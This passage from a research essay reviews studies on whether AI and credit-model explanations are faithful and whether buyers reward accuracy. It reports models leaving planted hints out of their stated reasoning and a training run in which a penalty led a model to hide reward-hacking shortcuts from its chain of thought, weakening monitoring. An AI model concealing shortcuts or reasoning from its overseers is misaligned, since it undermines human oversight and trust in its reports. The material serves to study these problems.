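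Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before. This is worrying for commercial chatbots, because their users often reveal their opinions but seldom give them unauthorised access to answers.

Young followed a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, which found lower rates of acknowledgement, at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can greatly affect the rate. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% instead of 53.9% under a second method, which counted certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent only the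 unclear cases to AI judges. The reasoning apparently often mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer.

Most users see the final answer but not the full reasoning. Young searched both for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the answers may omit the hint simply because a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for background. Either way, a user who relied on the answer text would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it.

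*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no artificial hints planted in them. One sign is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### When the clue is in an email

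Many commercial assistants now read a user's emails, notes and browsing history. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models disclose what they learn from such sources. In one scenario, a user wants advice about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns about the user's politics either from the user's message or from a file retrieved by a software tool. This information is either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

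The researchers measured how often the advice followed the user's preference without the reasoning stating a decision to tailor it:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so)

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and this is disclosed in the reasoning for 80% of them, then 10% of all answers follow the preference without disclosure. If it is disclosed for only 20% of them, that share is 40%.

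All 15 models stated the decision less often when the clue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Moving the clue from the message to a tool lowered the rate by 8 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. The models included some of the largest open ones of 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Telling them someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

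An AI model did the scoring. A second AI scorer reproduced the main findings but gave higher rates of disclosure for every model tested, so the exact figures are uncertain. A company that tested an assistant by putting hints in the questions would probably overestimate how much the assistant discloses when reading the company's files.

### Can a language model explain a credit decision?

Some vendors use language models to explain the decisions of other systems. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated two ways of doing this in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They trained two credit models, a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, on 39,239 past loans with 24 inputs each. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by their contribution to the prediction, which they calculated directly from the regression and with SHAP for the XGBoost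 model.

They first gave three commercial language models the correct ranking and told them to return it as a list. The only mistake in 3,000 attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed "2 Years" to "2 Months" in "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years". That error rate is excellent, but in a refusal letter this mistake could send an applicant looking for a missed payment that didn't exist.

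Next, the researchers withheld the ranking. They gave the language models the applicant's details, the predicted risk and whether the borrower had repaid, and asked for the four inputs that mattered most. Some runs also included two worked examples. The table shows how many of the four choices were correct on average. Choosing four of the 24 inputs at random would get 0.67 right on average.

| | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
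|---|---|---|
| **No examples** | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| **Two examples** | 0.7 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

Without examples, two of the three language models did worse than chance on the logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suggest that language models fall back on general beliefs about lending. Pratama and Tseng suspected the same of theirs.

The poor result isn't surprising, because the language models had no access to the credit model and could only guess how it worked. A newer language model might guess better but would still lack that access. A lender that pasted a refused application into a chatbot and asked for the reasons would get the same kind of guess.

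Geng and colleagues conclude that language models are suitable for narrating existing scores but not for replacing the method that calculates them. The claim about narration goes a little beyond their test, in which the models returned lists, not sentences. Pratama and Tseng's language model had the scores for the $92,000 applicant and still wrote a false account.

### Do users reward citations that support nothing?

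In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search products that answered in prose with citations. Paid raters first scored how helpful and informative an answer seemed, then opened the cited pages to see whether they supported it.

| | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support | Usefulness out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
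| Perplexity | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest usefulness score, while Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness score. Across the four products, citation accuracy and usefulness had an almost perfect inverse correlation (−0.96). At first sight, the market seems to penalise accuracy.

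Four products are too few to support that conclusion, and their usefulness scores differed by less than 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues also give a more ordinary explanation, which is that products with accurate citations tended to copy from the pages they cited. When asked what drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. The citations were accurate because the pages contained those words, but the answer didn't address the question. The raters, who hadn't yet opened the pages, were marking down irrelevant answers. If copying had been the only way to cite accurately, accuracy would have reduced sales, but a better product could have found a relevant page and summarised it correctly.

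Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, provide much better evidence on users' preferences. On a public website, they showed people answers to their own questions from two unnamed AI models with web search, and let them vote for the one they preferred. In seven weeks, they collected over 12,000 votes on 13 models. They analysed the votes with a standard formula for contests between pairs:

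chance that answer A beats answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers. The researchers estimated how much each feature of an answer added to its score. For about 800 conversations, an AI model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it.

If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one extra unit of supporting citations would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2% (a coefficient of 0.29 in the study), and one extra unit of irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.7% (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

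These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the votes. Users also preferred longer answers, which may have differed in other ways. If the citations did affect the votes, users gave almost as much credit for a citation that didn't support the claim as for one that did. Most of them probably never opened the cited page, because a wrong vote had no consequences for them.

### From votes to training

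Ratings like these can affect how chatbots are trained as well as which ones people choose. A developer can collect pairs of answers with users' votes and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then has the chatbot write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liu and colleagues cite two early systems, from 2021 and 2022, that learned from human preferences in this way to answer questions and supply evidence.

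A reward model trained on the Search Arena votes might give an irrelevant citation almost the same score as a supporting one. Training a chatbot with it would then encourage more citations of both kinds. Finding a loosely related page takes less work than finding one that supports the exact claim, so the chatbot could drift towards citing loosely related pages. By not checking citations, users could unintentionally make the product cite less accurately than before.

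That is an inference about what could happen, and the study gives no indication that a vendor trained on its votes without correcting for the problem. Miroyan and colleagues say preference data may be valuable for improving models, and suggest combining reward models with objective measures, such as whether a citation supports the claim. A developer that did so could still benefit from users' ratings without rewarding citations that add no support.

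### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers often let a model attempt many tasks and reward it for high scores. The model can sometimes get a high score by a shortcut, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Training therefore rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked.

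*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name. During the training run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but the model kept taking shortcuts. Features of its solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

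If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start, 89 would have appeared in the model's reasoning and 11 would have been omitted. By the end, there would have been 126, with 80 in the reasoning and 46 omitted. A supervisor who relied on the reasoning would have seen a small improvement, although the number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have been even more reassured.

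Training makes whatever raises the score more common. The penalty lowered the score for mentioning shortcuts, but using them still earned points. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts, but it scored higher by using them without mentioning them. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning generally has this effect. Google also examined a comparable run after hiding the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

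The same thing could happen if a developer rewarded a model for reasoning that looks careful. People might give higher ratings to a chain of thought that leads steadily to an answer than to one that mentions relying on a professor's opinion. A model trained on those ratings could keep relying on the professor's opinion but leave it out of the chain of thought.

Google's accident shows that pressure on the wording can hide the behaviour, but not that customers exert such pressure. The developer applied the penalty by mistake, in a small run that was not part of any product, and no customer rated the reasoning or bought the model. Whether customers do so has to be tested with [experiments that let people choose between explanations].

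### Who has a reason to want the truth?

A citation is much easier to check than a reason for refusing a loan, because anyone can open the page. Liu and colleagues' raters took about four minutes per answer, including scoring its usefulness, and earned $1 for each answer with citations. At that rate, a company choosing between two products could check 200 answers from each for $400. A law firm would have to pay its own staff far more to do this, but it would also lose far more if it sent a client advice that the cited page didn't support. The firm therefore has both a motive and a practical way to reward accurate citations, and a vendor with accurate citations could prove it with a small sample.

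Ordinary users also respond to the substance of an answer, not only its appearance. Miroyan and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, on a general chat site with the citations switched off. For simple factual questions, people preferred the version that could search, and since they couldn't see its sources, they must have preferred the content of its answers. Better information can therefore sell a product even to people who never check a citation, but this preference doesn't reward the vendor for making the citations accurate.

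Developers themselves can use faithful reasoning to monitor their models. After an OpenAI agent took part in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring chains of thought would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. A developer that trained its models to write reassuring reasoning would weaken this safeguard. According to Dragan and Popa, Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it gives the accidental run as an example of why.

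Restraint of this kind may not be enough. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained a model in a way that made it exploit hints for reward, the hints appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Developers also have commercial reasons to move away from readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that a model that reasons without putting each step into words could be more efficient and more capable. A developer may hesitate to give up those gains unless its competitors do too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline it had disclosed. The disclosure drew criticism from the press and a US senator, but Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to protect readable reasoning. A more faithful product could therefore lose to competitors because it is less efficient or less capable, even if no customer has anything to hide.

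The developer's interest in accuracy also covers only the full chain of thought, which its own staff and monitoring software read. A customer who sees a summary is like the refused borrower, whose letter may come from a different tool than the one the bank's engineers use. A developer could leave the full chain of thought alone, as Google does, and still adjust the summaries until customers liked them.

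## Given a choice, which explanations do people want?

A lender that refused even a free check of its explanation tool would probably be afraid of the result. Chan (2026) ran a similar test on individuals in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, and their choices could determine who received real loans of $10,000. They could see an AI's prediction about a borrower and decline the explanation.

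### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of unemployed borrowers, according to Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026). The AI gave one borrower in each pair less than a 10% chance of default and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper.

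The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction. According to Altiorem, they were also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when Chan presented it as a check on sensitive characteristics. The difference faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' race and gender.

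Avoiding the explanation made the decision easier. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, which implies a rise from about 18% to 26%. Anyone with a repayment bonus who did this risked losing it. Chan considers the pattern consistent with wilful ignorance. Chan could vary the bonus and the subject of the explanation separately, so the pattern is stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance than one lawyer's remark, in Black and colleagues' interviews, that voluntary testing can create legal risk.

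The effect was modest, however. The type of bonus accounts for a gap of only about nine points, while more than half of participants declined the explanation overall. Most of those who declined for reasons other than the bonus may not have been interested.

Loan officers who declined an explanation also risked a penalty if other people found out. In another part of the experiment, participants could reduce a loan officer's earnings. They took 13.3% from officers with a repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

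Participants in the experiment avoided explanations they expected to be revealing, but they didn't choose between faithful and unfaithful ones, so the result doesn't show that people prefer false explanations. They were also online workers with a dollar at stake, while a bank's purchasing team has lawyers, regulators and colleagues to consider. Since avoidance faded when Chan hid race and gender, lenders that don't record race might be less inclined to avoid explanations, unless they suspect their model is using proxies for race.

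The fading suggests how a market could favor less faithful explanations. If a model relied on race, an explanation limited to finances would be less faithful but easier to sell to someone who didn't want to know. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for the study, included one version with SHAP reasons based on finances alone and another that added race and gender. Letting participants choose between these two versions would have been a more direct test.

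### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment removed the moral conflict. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid, and could buy an explanation to help them. The AI had labelled one loan high risk, and the explanation would reveal whether this was because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment.

After stating how much they would pay, participants learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because they now had good reason to disregard the high-risk label if the gap had caused it, but not if something else had. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through the reasoning.

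These participants had nothing to hide and would have earned more from better predictions. A bank could make the same mistake by underestimating how much explanations would help its loan officers. An officer who knows why an applicant left a job can correct the model's prediction, but only if the explanation accurately shows whether the job affected that prediction. Low demand for explanations is therefore weak evidence that buyers fear them.

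### How data scientists settle a disagreement

Specialists should be better at judging explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used tools such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

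Krishna and colleagues surveyed another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from seven inputs whether criminal defendants were at high risk of reoffending, and explained its predictions with six methods. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations and said which one in each pair they would rely on if the two disagreed.

In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. At least one said they would try to measure fidelity. Participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, about two-thirds of the time when it was one of the two options.

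The best SHAP tools beat LIME on complex models in the FinRegLab tests, so a method's name is some guide to quality, but you can't tell from it which SHAP tools are weak. Survey participants also had no access to the model, so they could not have tested the explanations they were given.

In what appears to be the same survey, 32% of 25 practitioners also chose a method because its explanations were plausible, according to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023). One data scientist interviewed by Krishna and colleagues would trust a model's prediction to refuse a loan if the explanation showed that a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, but not if it showed that the bankruptcy counted against it. If the second explanation were the faithful one, it would be a sign that something was wrong with the model, and anyone who picked the more plausible explanation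 would miss it.

### Do empty and false explanations win trust?

Most people who receive an explanation have no second one to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with help from a language model. Some suggestions came with an explanation that the researchers had told the model to make false. When participants rated responses one at a time, they gave them all about the same trust score, close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower.

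This gives some hope for tenders, where evaluators compare several products. But the participants could not see how the model had chosen its headlines, so they must have rated the false explanations lower because they sounded worse. They would presumably have preferred a false explanation that sounded better than a true one.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) examined explanations that are true but empty. In the study, 189 participants practised choosing when hypothetical retirees should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. One group got useful explanations, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group got empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 would pay the retiree the most. A third got none.

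In a later test without explanations, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those who had received empty ones and 2.9 for those who had received none. Yet people who had received useful explanations and those who had received empty ones were equally satisfied with the AI. A vendor that relied on customer satisfaction surveys wouldn't learn that its explanations were empty. But empty explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did, so the result doesn't support the claim that any explanation will please customers.

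Explanations can also persuade people to accept an AI's answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Four of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly. The last column below is calculated from the paper's published accuracy figures.

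| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An explanation defending the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, an explanation defending the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 5, so it helped people a little on balance. They nevertheless call the reasoning and the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. The groups were so small that the 5-point rise could be chance. Giving arguments for and against the answer was the only format that clearly made people more sceptical of wrong answers.

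Participants found the written reasoning and its summary the least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They preferred the explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after the first model had answered. The written reasoning may also have been unfaithful, but it and its summary were the only explanations that came from the first model's own work on the problem.

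Experience may not protect people from persuasive explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. The study found that AI systems that explain their reasoning may lead to worse decisions than systems that only make a recommendation.

Bad explanations don't always win trust, though. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019), 327 people sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive with help from a program. The program highlighted the words that had most influenced its decision, random words or nothing. When the program was right 76% of the time, random highlights reduced trust but faithful ones did not. When it was right 97% of the time, both kinds reduced trust, so a vendor with a very accurate model might earn more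 trust by explaining nothing. Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did.

Random words are easy to spot because they often look silly. The experiment shows that customers may respond badly to nonsense, but it doesn't show that they would notice a false explanation that highlighted a believable word.

The form of an explanation can also matter to people. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that counterfactual explanations of targeted ads and loan decisions were unpopular with users, although counterfactuals are among the easiest explanations to test.

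### What happens when people see a faithfulness score?

In all these experiments, people had to guess whether an explanation was faithful, whereas *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) gave participants a faithfulness score for each one. It asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine advising a company or regulator on whether to adopt various image models. Each model came with a heat map, whose score was either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. Some maps marked the part of the image an expert would look at, and others marked an irrelevant part. The researchers invented the models and scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

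The doctors, who were the experts on chest X-rays, tended to recommend models whose maps marked a sensible place, while the students tended to follow the score. The researchers then reversed the roles by teaching the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from female ones. Now the students favoured sensible maps and the doctors followed the score, so a short lesson was apparently enough to change what people looked for.

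If this holds for real purchases, publishing faithfulness scores could have the least effect on the people best qualified to evaluate a product. A bank might ask its most experienced loan officers to compare explanation tools, and they would prefer the one whose reasons matched their own. Martens and colleagues' credit officer, who distrusted a model because its explanations cited factors other than income, behaved similarly.

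The evidence is thin, however. The study had only 44 participants, and the main analysis left out anyone who did not fit the role of expert or layperson. Some results for laypeople were not statistically significant. Participants also made recommendations without spending any money. A search found no studies in which people paid more for an explanation after learning its measured faithfulness, so how much more a company could charge for a faithful product is unknown.

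### Should explanations be plausible at all?

Researchers often reward plausibility themselves. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites a review of 181 papers that each introduced an explanation method and tested it quantitatively. Plausibility was the most common of twelve criteria, used in 68 of the papers. The usual test compares an explanation with one from a person, as the chest X-ray audits did.

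The paper recommends abandoning this criterion, even for methods that are reasonably faithful. People and models reach decisions differently, so a human explanation is the wrong standard for judging a model's. Making a method more plausible without changing the model also makes the model's wrong predictions look better, which makes them harder for users to spot.

A theorem in the paper sets out the cost. Suppose that explanations are equally plausible whether the AI is right or wrong, so that users accept the same share q of its answers in both cases and otherwise rely on their own judgement. Then

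team accuracy = q × AI accuracy + (1 − q) × human accuracy

Here the team's accuracy is a weighted average of the AI's and the person's, so it can never beat the better of the two. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and the person accepts 70% of the AI's answers, the team is right 87% of the time, 3 points less than if it left every decision to the AI.

The team can be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone if the AI's explanations are more plausible when it is right. Suppose the person accepts 90% of the AI's right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones, and is still right 80% of the time on the rest. The team's accuracy rises to 93.8%. The paper therefore accepts plausibility as a way to help users catch errors, provided that developers make explanations less plausible when predictions are wrong.

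The supporting data are suggestive but have weaknesses. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans, first alone and then with an AI's opinion and heat map. On average, they rated the heat map's plausibility 6.5 out of 10 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.8 when it didn't. Some may have agreed with the AI before they saw the map, which could have made the map seem more plausible. In a comparison of 16 explanation methods, the more plausible methods gave convincing explanations for wrong predictions more often, partly because an explanation counted as convincing only if it was plausible.

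An explanation that nobody understands is useless too. Papenmeier and colleagues mention faithful explanations of an image model that made no sense to people. A hospital or bank would have little reason to buy such explanations, however well they scored on a test. The paper acknowledges that users can learn nothing from a heat map they can't interpret, and that plausible content makes an explanation easier to follow.

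Its answer is that an explanation can be clear without being plausible. Suppose a model identifies a bee in a photograph by the flower the bee is sitting on. A heat map over the flower might only confuse people, but adding a caption stating that the model used the flower would help them understand the decision and see that the model had learned the wrong thing. A refusal letter could likewise state a strange reason clearly.

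## What would make accurate explanations worth buying and selling?

Nobody knows how much more buyers would pay for a more faithful explanation, but at least one vendor advertises accuracy as a reason to choose its product. In its 2025 white paper, Zest AI tells lenders that rival methods have probably given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons, and that the reasons its own method gives have passed a test. It calls such evidence "a base requirement" for a supplier of credit models and says each client's documentation includes it.

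### A vendor that advertises accuracy

Zest AI criticises two rival methods, LIME and drop-one. It says the FinRegLab study showed LIME to be inaccurate for machine-learning credit models. Drop-one removes a single input, or sets it to a more typical value, and records how far the score changes. Lenders commonly use it to explain logistic regressions, but Zest AI says it fails on more complex models because it ignores interactions between inputs.

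That criticism is fair when either of two problems triggers the same penalty, because drop-one attributes the penalty to neither when an applicant has both. But Shapley methods can go wrong too. In the earlier example, correcting either the short credit history or the heavy card use would have helped the applicant most. Drop-one would have ranked those two reasons first, while baseline Shapley left both out of a two-reason letter.

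Zest AI cites the FinRegLab study's praise for the best SHAP tools, but the results were anonymous, so a lender can't tell whether Zest AI's tool was one of them. Zest AI also writes that no other approach performed better on simple or complex models. That claim fits the look-alike results, but when the researchers changed the named inputs, LIME did better on average on the logistic regression.

The white paper adds Zest AI's own test. In its hypothetical example, a model gives an applicant called Marie a 58% risk of default, and her letter lists recent delinquencies as the main reason. That reason is based on three inputs, her delinquencies over the past 30, 60 and 90 days. The tester replaces all three with an approved borrower's values and runs the model again. Her risk falls to 27%, and recent delinquencies are no longer the top reason. The tester repeats this with other approved borrowers'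 values, and accepts the reason if the score consistently improves and the reason consistently drops out of the top five.

Zest AI ran the test on one of its real credit models. For the eight reasons it reports, the score improved by 15% to 53% on average, and the reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking. Testing whole reasons improves on the FinRegLab study, which could only test individual inputs. But the paper doesn't give the number of applicants, or show how another method or randomly chosen reasons would have done. The fall in ranking is also weak evidence, because the ranking comes from the same Shapley calculation that the test is supposed to check.

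The rest of the test is itself a version of drop-one, applied to a group of inputs. It can show that a stated reason counted against the applicant, but not that it counted more than the reasons the letter left out, so the letter that omitted both short history and heavy card use would pass. Zest AI could fix this by also reporting how much the score improves when the tester changes the omitted reasons.

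Zest AI says its methods don't approximate the model. Shapley methods, unlike LIME, don't, but software may still have to estimate Shapley values when the model isn't built from decision trees. For neural networks, Zest AI uses Integrated Gradients, which software normally estimates from a limited number of points. The error is often small, but buyers shouldn't assume that "no approximation" means every number is exact.

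*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) describes another problem that remains even when the arithmetic is exact. When two inputs are closely correlated, SHAP sometimes gives one a positive value and the other a negative one. A tool that ranks inputs individually and selects the largest positive values could then cite one measure of late payments against an applicant and omit another that partly offsets it. Grouping related inputs before ranking them reduces this problem.

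Zest AI reports more than 600 active models. Its business depends on lenders accepting complex models that need separate explanations, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with models that don't need them.

### Models that need no separate explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for inherently interpretable models. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. This argument works better against surrogates than against Shapley values, which divide up a model's score but don't imitate the model.

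Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful inputs, such as credit files. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, for example, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions significantly.

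Zest AI replies that even simple credit models use a few dozen inputs, and that lenders rely on computers to produce reasons from them. Both points are true, but a computer that lists where an applicant lost points on a scorecard has far less room to misdescribe the model. Zest AI also says that choosing an interpretable model "almost always means giving up significant accuracy". In support, it describes lenders that approved more Black and Hispanic borrowers after switching to machine learning, but those cases don't show how the newest interpretable models would have performed.

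Researchers usually measure a credit model's accuracy by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random borrower who defaults as riskier than a random one who repays. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points out of 100. Few lenders would give up that much accuracy to send letters that explain their decisions better.

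Interpretable models have improved since then. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so the reasons for a score come directly from the curves. Schwartz and colleagues trained one on loans from the lending platform Lending Club and tested it on later loans. Its AUC was 0.674, compared with 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. They didn't tune the models extensively, so XGBoost might have scored highest with more tuning.

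Tests on data from many fields also suggest that the gap is often small. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report that their model, which also adds up separate effects, ranked in the top third on a large benchmark against about 30 other methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification tasks such as predicting default, so a lender would have to try several methods on its own data.

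Zest AI's claim that such models can be hard to understand is better supported. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the effects an EBM learns for pairs of inputs are often too irregular to interpret or check. Schwartz and colleagues found one such effect that made high earners who wanted small loans look riskier than low earners who wanted large ones. The reasons from such a model are still faithful, and an odd reason can help the lender find a fault. On six benchmarks, Koike's simpler version was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include pairs.

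A lender can also keep a complex model but restrict it. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) made models like XGBoost follow common-sense rules, such as never letting a higher debt burden lower the predicted risk. Across five credit datasets, this reduced AUC by between almost nothing and 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on the large ones. The model would still need a separate explanation, but an applicant told to reduce their debts could be sure that doing so wouldn't raise their predicted risk.

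So "almost always" and "significant" both look too strong. But even a tiny loss of accuracy can cost a large lender money, and the modellers Black and colleagues interviewed often refused to accept any.

Sellers have a different objection, which is that a transparent model may be hard to profit from. US courts use COMPAS, a secret commercial system with more than 130 factors, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences did equally well on data from one Florida county. This evidence hadn't changed the courts' preference for proprietary systems. A company can charge for COMPAS, but Rudin sees no clear way to profit from the three rules because anybody could copy them.

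Credit scoring is more promising for sellers of interpretable models, because lenders also pay for data, maintenance and support. The credit bureau Equifax developed NeuroDecision, a network whose reason codes come from the scoring model itself. Rudin welcomes companies that sell interpretable software but doubts that it is better than free interpretable software. One company's decision trees often performed no better than a method from 1984.

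### How pollution auditors became more honest

Independent checks might help buyers of post-hoc explanations, but only if the checkers have a reason to be honest. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The law required heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The typical price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, less than the researchers estimated the measurements cost, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

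The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system. Under this system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

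Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants cutting the most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones. The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most.

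A lender that hires a company to validate its explanations can replace a validator that reports bad news, just as a Gujarat plant could replace its auditor under the old system. A regulator could assign validators at random, pay them from a levy on lenders and repeat a fifth of their tests. Repeating a test is easier for a model than for a plant's emissions, because a stored model will give the same score next month.

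The comparison has two weaknesses. Gujarat's auditors measured set pollutants against legal limits, whereas faithfulness has several competing measures and no legal limit. Gujarat's regulator also often punished violations, and could close plants or have their electricity cut off, so plants had a strong reason to clean up once the readings became reliable. The CFPB's published account of the car lenders mentions no fine, so honest validation reports might change much less.

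### What liability did in a laboratory market

Dulleck and colleagues tested two safeguards in their laboratory market, separately and together. Verifiability let customers see which product they had received, and liability required sellers to supply a product good enough to solve the customer's problem. The table shows the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| | One seller per customer | Customers choose among sellers |
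|---|---|---|
| **Neither safeguard** | 18% | 13% |
| **Verifiability** | 16% | 34% |
| **Liability** | 84% | 92% |
| **Both** | 81% | 88% |

With one seller per customer, prices were about a tenth higher under liability than with neither safeguard, but customers still earned twice as much. Liability would likewise help a careful vendor of explanations, because a careless competitor could no longer undercut it by spending less on accuracy.

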